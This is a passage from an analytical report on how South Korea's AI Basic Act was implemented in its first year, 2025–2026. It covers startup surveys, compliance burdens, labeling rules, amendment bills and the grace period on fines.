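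The groups also objected that a hospital using AI for diagnosis, a bank using it for loans or an employer using it for hiring would count only as a "user" and would not have to give anyone an explanation. The ministry's summary of the draft gives job seekers facing sex discrimination in hiring as an example of people whose rights an impact assessment should consider. But the assessment is voluntary, so job seekers benefit only if the startup chooses to do one.

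The groups saw the delayed fines as one more sign that nobody would enforce the law. The government argued that companies needed time to prepare and said it would spend the period advising them. An official had said in September that the law was meant to guide rather than punish. This is a reasonable defense of a first year without fines, particularly with the decree still unfinished, but it would be a poor defense of a second or third.

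South Korea's human rights commission also warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create loopholes, according to the analyst Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Companies had instead feared that vague wording would cover too much.

Oh Byung-il, the director of the Digital Justice Network, made the most basic criticism, that the Act bans nothing. He contrasted it with the EU's law and its bans on face recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition at work and in schools. He simplified the face recognition ban, which covers only live identification for law enforcement and has exceptions. But he was right about the Korean Act, which treats police use of biometric data as high-impact AI and permits it subject to the duties in Article 34. The ministry's November announcement did not address his criticism. A decree could hardly have added bans, since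 the Act contains no prohibition for it to specify further.

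## The start date and the first year, December 2025 to December 2026

By December 2025 companies knew that the ministry would not fine them for at least a year, but the enforcement decree was still a draft, so they did not yet know exactly what they had to do.

### The Startup Alliance survey

On 3 December, Startup Alliance, a group that supports startups and speaks for them in policy debates, published a survey of 101 AI startups. The headline figure, in Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, was that 98% had no system for complying with the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* gives the breakdown:

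- 2% were "establishing and preparing a response plan"
- 48.5% did not know the details of the law and were unprepared
- 48.5% knew about the law but were not responding adequately

These figures add up to 99%, which corresponds to 100 of the 101 companies (2, 49 and 49). The two companies in the first group were still working on a plan, though later coverage often described them as "prepared".

All of the companies answered before the final decree and guidelines existed, and possibly well before. Startup Alliance also surveyed 101 AI startups online about government AI policy from 10 to 19 September 2025. Both sets of answers may come from the same survey, since the number of companies is the same. If so, the companies replied within two weeks of the first draft decree.

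Startup Alliance was campaigning for clearer rules, and startups that wanted relief had a reason to call themselves unready. The survey also doesn't measure how many companies would break the law in January. A startup with a simple chatbot might need only a notice and a label, while one selling automated hiring software would need a risk plan, but the survey would count both as equally unprepared.

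The survey is still fairly good evidence that few startups had begun preparing. Even in a random sample, 2 out of 101 would be compatible with a true figure of up to about 7%, but the sample would have to be enormously biased for a majority to have been well prepared.

The survey is weaker as an argument for delay. Nearly half of the companies did not know the details of a law that the Assembly had passed almost a year earlier, and three more years would have helped them only if they had used the time to prepare. Companies that knew the law had a better excuse, since nobody could complete a compliance plan before the decree was final.

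### What startups said compliance cost them

A policy officer at a Series B startup told Asia Business Daily that he had 420 pages of lower-level rules and guidelines to review and could do almost nothing else. He thought his company was relatively lucky because many others had nobody to assign to the job.

Reading 420 pages takes days. The larger task comes afterward, when a company has to rewrite its notices, work out which functions of its product use AI and set up internal checks. Most startups have no lawyer on staff, so those that took the law seriously also sought advice from law firms. The ministry published its guidelines only the day before the Act took effect, so much of this work could not start earlier.

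Labeling caused a different problem. Jung Jieun, head of the company KODIT, said it was extremely hard to tell whether AI had edited part of a work or generated all of it, and that it was unclear how much AI involvement requires a label. For example, an illustrator might draw a character by hand and have AI fill in the background. Jung also called it excessive to hold AI companies responsible when users remove a watermark.

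Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance said that startups increasingly treated their technology as high-impact from the development stage, in case it turned out to be. If so, they were spending money to comply with Article 34 when they probably did not have to, since the ministry thought very few existing systems qualified as high-impact. But she gave no figures, and her claim is hard to reconcile with her own organization's survey, in which almost no respondents had a compliance plan.

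### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. Korean critics of the Act soon cited the proposal. Financial News' *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial of 14 December, told South Korea to consider why the EU had legislated first and then chosen to wait. It argued that European countries already trailed the United States and China and that strict rules would hold them back further, though it acknowledged that American technology companies had also lobbied for the delay.

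Park Seong-ho of the internet association had argued in February that Korean companies would have no foreign practice to copy, and the proposal strengthened his argument. Under the EU's original timetable, South Korea's duties for high-impact AI would have started about six months before the EU's main high-risk rules. The postponement would widen that gap to almost two years.

The editorial presented the EU's decision as already made, although the change became law only in the summer of 2026. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also cites an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system per year, which companies will still have to pay once the rules apply.

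The EU postponed some duties but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for those to identify chatbots and label AI output, as Lee Kwang-wook (2026) points out in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. The Hwang bill had not treated such duties separately from the rest.

The ministry announced the Korean grace period in September, two months before the European Commission proposed the EU's delays. Seungmin Helen Lee names those delays as one reason for the grace period, but the proposal can at most have made an existing decision easier to defend.

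### The December amendment and the Hwang bill

The Assembly did amend the Act before it took effect, but not to delay it. It passed the amendment on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes that were almost entirely about promoting AI:

- Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services.
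- The state may help people who have difficulty using AI products with the cost.
- Ministries can use a government venture fund to support AI startups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission.

The reorganization of the National AI Strategy Committee and support for specialists took effect on 22 January. Provisions that needed a further decree, including the one on public purchasing, followed on 21 July.

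None of these changes alters Articles 31 to 35. Those articles took effect on 22 January 2026, so Hwang's attempt to postpone them to 2029 failed.

The Assembly was able to change the Act three weeks before the start date, so lack of time is at most part of the reason the ministry suspended the fines without an amendment.

### The roundtable and the final terms

On 6 January 2026, Hwang and Startup Alliance held a roundtable at the Assembly. Startups repeatedly said the Act was still too vague to prepare for. Lee Hoyoung, the head of Toonsquare, complained that the boundaries between users, service providers and developers were unclear.

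Hwang replied that the government was trying to include only the minimum necessary regulation, but that the industry still had real concerns. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*, she promised to keep listening after the act took effect and to "make improvements as needed". This was much less than the relief she had sought in October.

Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who had criticized the definition of high-impact AI at the February 2025 hearing, wanted work on fixing the law to begin immediately. "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation," he said in Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His association had already sent proposed amendments to the Assembly.

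The Act took effect on 22 January with all its duties in force. The promised year without fines would last until at least 22 January 2027, and a new support desk would advise companies free of charge. The ministry also held off on fact-finding investigations, except in very serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

The pause in investigations largely addressed, for now, the startups' fear of malicious complaints. A court could still read the exception for human rights violations broadly, because high-impact AI is defined partly by its effects on basic rights.

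The support desk opened at the Korea AI and software industry association in Seoul. Its staff can explain the rules but do not decide whether a system is high-impact. A company that wants a ruling from the ministry must submit an outline of its product and training data, according to Lee Keun-woo's *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). Some startups were reluctant to hand over internal information even to get advice. One of their representatives told Asia Business Daily that having a support channel and submitting material to it are "completely different matters".

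### What companies asked in 2026

The desk had received 461 online consultations by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The largest group, 212, concerned transparency, and 117 concerned high-impact AI. Companies had already raised both subjects at the first hearing.

The total, about 13 questions a week, is not large for a law that covers any company selling a product built on generative AI. But it probably understates the difficulty companies had, because bigger companies can ask their own lawyers and some small ones did not want to ask the government.

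The guidelines had settled an earlier question about labels by allowing invisible watermarks, as long as the company also tells people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complained that this condition leaves little reason to choose invisible watermarks. A lawyer quoted by 조 thought the duty should fall on the developers of AI models, who have the technical means to embed such marks, rather than on companies that only use the models.

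The guidelines narrowed the category of high-impact AI but did not end the arguments about its limits. Lee Keun-woo warns that leaving the final hiring decision to a person may not protect an employer whose staff simply copy a program's ranking. He argues that a person's name on the approval form would hardly prove that a person made the decision.

At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the harder case of a bank that builds its own AI and uses it to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an AI business operator. It might then not even have to tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang did not say that this reading was correct, but she wanted the law to rule it out, because people who don't know that AI was involved can't easily challenge the result.

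She also asked whether the Act's entry on hiring and loan decisions extends to setting insurance premiums, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact. That is a sensible response to an unclear law, but it adds compliance work that the Act does not require.

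Kang's bank example supports the civil society groups' case as much as industry's. The vague wording that makes the law hard for a company to apply may also leave the loan applicant unprotected. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act did not deal adequately with compensation for people harmed by AI, or with how developers and operators should share responsibility. He wanted the Assembly to assess the economic and social effects of any new rules first, which it was not required to do for the original Act.

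Lee gives the example of Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, the month the Act took effect, users could get Grok to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit images. The Act would require a label on such an image but would do nothing else for the person in it. Lee adds that xAI could be fined for leaving the label off, though in fact it would first have to defy a corrective order.

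### Nine bills in six weeks

Lawmakers filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes seven of them with their lead sponsors:

| Lead sponsor | Party | Proposed change | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | Make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems | Tightens |
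| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | State that companies may use non-personal data to train AI | Loosens |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as color correction or generating a background, from labeling | Loosens |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI | Tightens, for public bodies |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | Make developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add labels that people can recognize | Divides the duty |
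| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety | Tightens |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | Treat AI that significantly affects job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management as high-impact | Tightens |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the government must protect as vulnerable to AI. By 7 August, seven of the nine bills had gone to the committee.

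Several of the bills address complaints from 2025 and early 2026. Kim Woo-young's bill would cover the illustrator's AI-generated background, though someone would still have to decide when editing stops being "simple". Ahn Cheol-soo's would give the developer and the service provider separate tasks, as the technology allows. Jeon's would close the gap civil society groups had found in the treatment of workplace monitoring, at least where the AI influences decisions about workers.

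None of the bills that 안 describes would postpone the duties. Lawmakers from both main parties were now proposing changes to particular rules instead.

The international argument had also changed. In early 2025 the critics could cite JD Vance and Emmanuel Macron. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety checks could keep up. 윤 (2026) observed in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* that Article 32 of South Korea's Act already set safety duties for such models. That overstates what the Act has achieved so far, because Article 32 probably applies to only a few American models.

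### Big business asks for 19 changes

Both startups and large companies were still unhappy. In September, Startup Alliance included AI regulation in a booklet of 12 issues for the Assembly's annual audit, as Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026) reports. On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, said it had sent the ministry 19 requests for changes to the Act.

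The federation's first concern was AI that a company builds for its own staff. It wanted the law to treat such tools differently from commercial services, even when several companies in the same business group share them, unless the tools are high-impact. This overlaps with Kang's bank example, but the exception for high-impact systems should keep the loan program subject to the law.

Several other requests concerned how duties are divided among companies. If a company turns a general-purpose tool into a high-impact service, the federation wanted that company, rather than the original developer, to manage the risk. CCIA had asked for much the same in 2025. The federation also proposed requiring developers to give information about safety measures to the companies that use their systems, in place of the duty to publish it on a website. Those companies need the information more than the general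 public does, and at present developers only have to make an effort to supply it. But outsiders would lose access to the little information they can see now.

The federation also thought the definition of generative AI might cover programs that only produce a score or a probability, which would then need notices and labels. It asked for a definition limited to AI made for creating things like text, pictures and video.

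Its best evidence that the government had not been ready was the delay in finishing two official notices. According to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026), the ministry had published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact AI operators in March and one on safety measures for very large models in July, but both were still unfinished at the end of October, nine months after the duties had begun. The second affects very few companies, but the first matters to any startup writing a risk plan under Article 34, which has a binding duty but no final official explanation of how to meet it.

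Busan Ilbo describes no requests for a new delay. The federation wanted different duties, which suggests that the duties still mattered to large companies despite a year without fines.

### New guidance and the end of the grace period

The ministry has begun revising its January 2026 guidelines on which systems are high-impact and what their operators must do. 서울신문's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reported on 17 September that the ministry was aiming to publish the new version in January 2027, and by mid-2027 at the latest. The ministry hopes the revision will reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport.

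More changes to the Act are likely. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The exception is defense and security, which the Act does not cover. They will get a separate law, as the previous science minister suggested in December 2024. Ha Jung-woo, formerly of Naver and now the committee's full-time vice-chair, said in the Electronic Times that he wanted AI law to be predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

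The first year has tested the predictions about enforcement much less than those about clarity. Neither Lee's July review nor Busan Ilbo's October report mentions a fine or an investigation under the Act. That is only weak evidence that there were none, but there was little opportunity for either because fines were suspended and investigations were limited to the most serious cases. Nobody can yet say whether rivals would have flooded the ministry with malicious complaints, as startups feared.

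심 (2026) reported in October, in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had praised a first year built around guidance instead of punishment as a possible reference for other countries. AWS is a large AI provider, so it would naturally like a year without penalties.

Lee wants the government to end the grace period and phase in enforcement, with higher fines. In July she said it was an open question whether the grace period would be extended beyond January 2027, and at the end of October the official minimum was still one year. If the government does not extend the grace period and the ministry issues the new guidelines at the last possible moment, it could fine companies for about five months under guidelines it is already rewriting.
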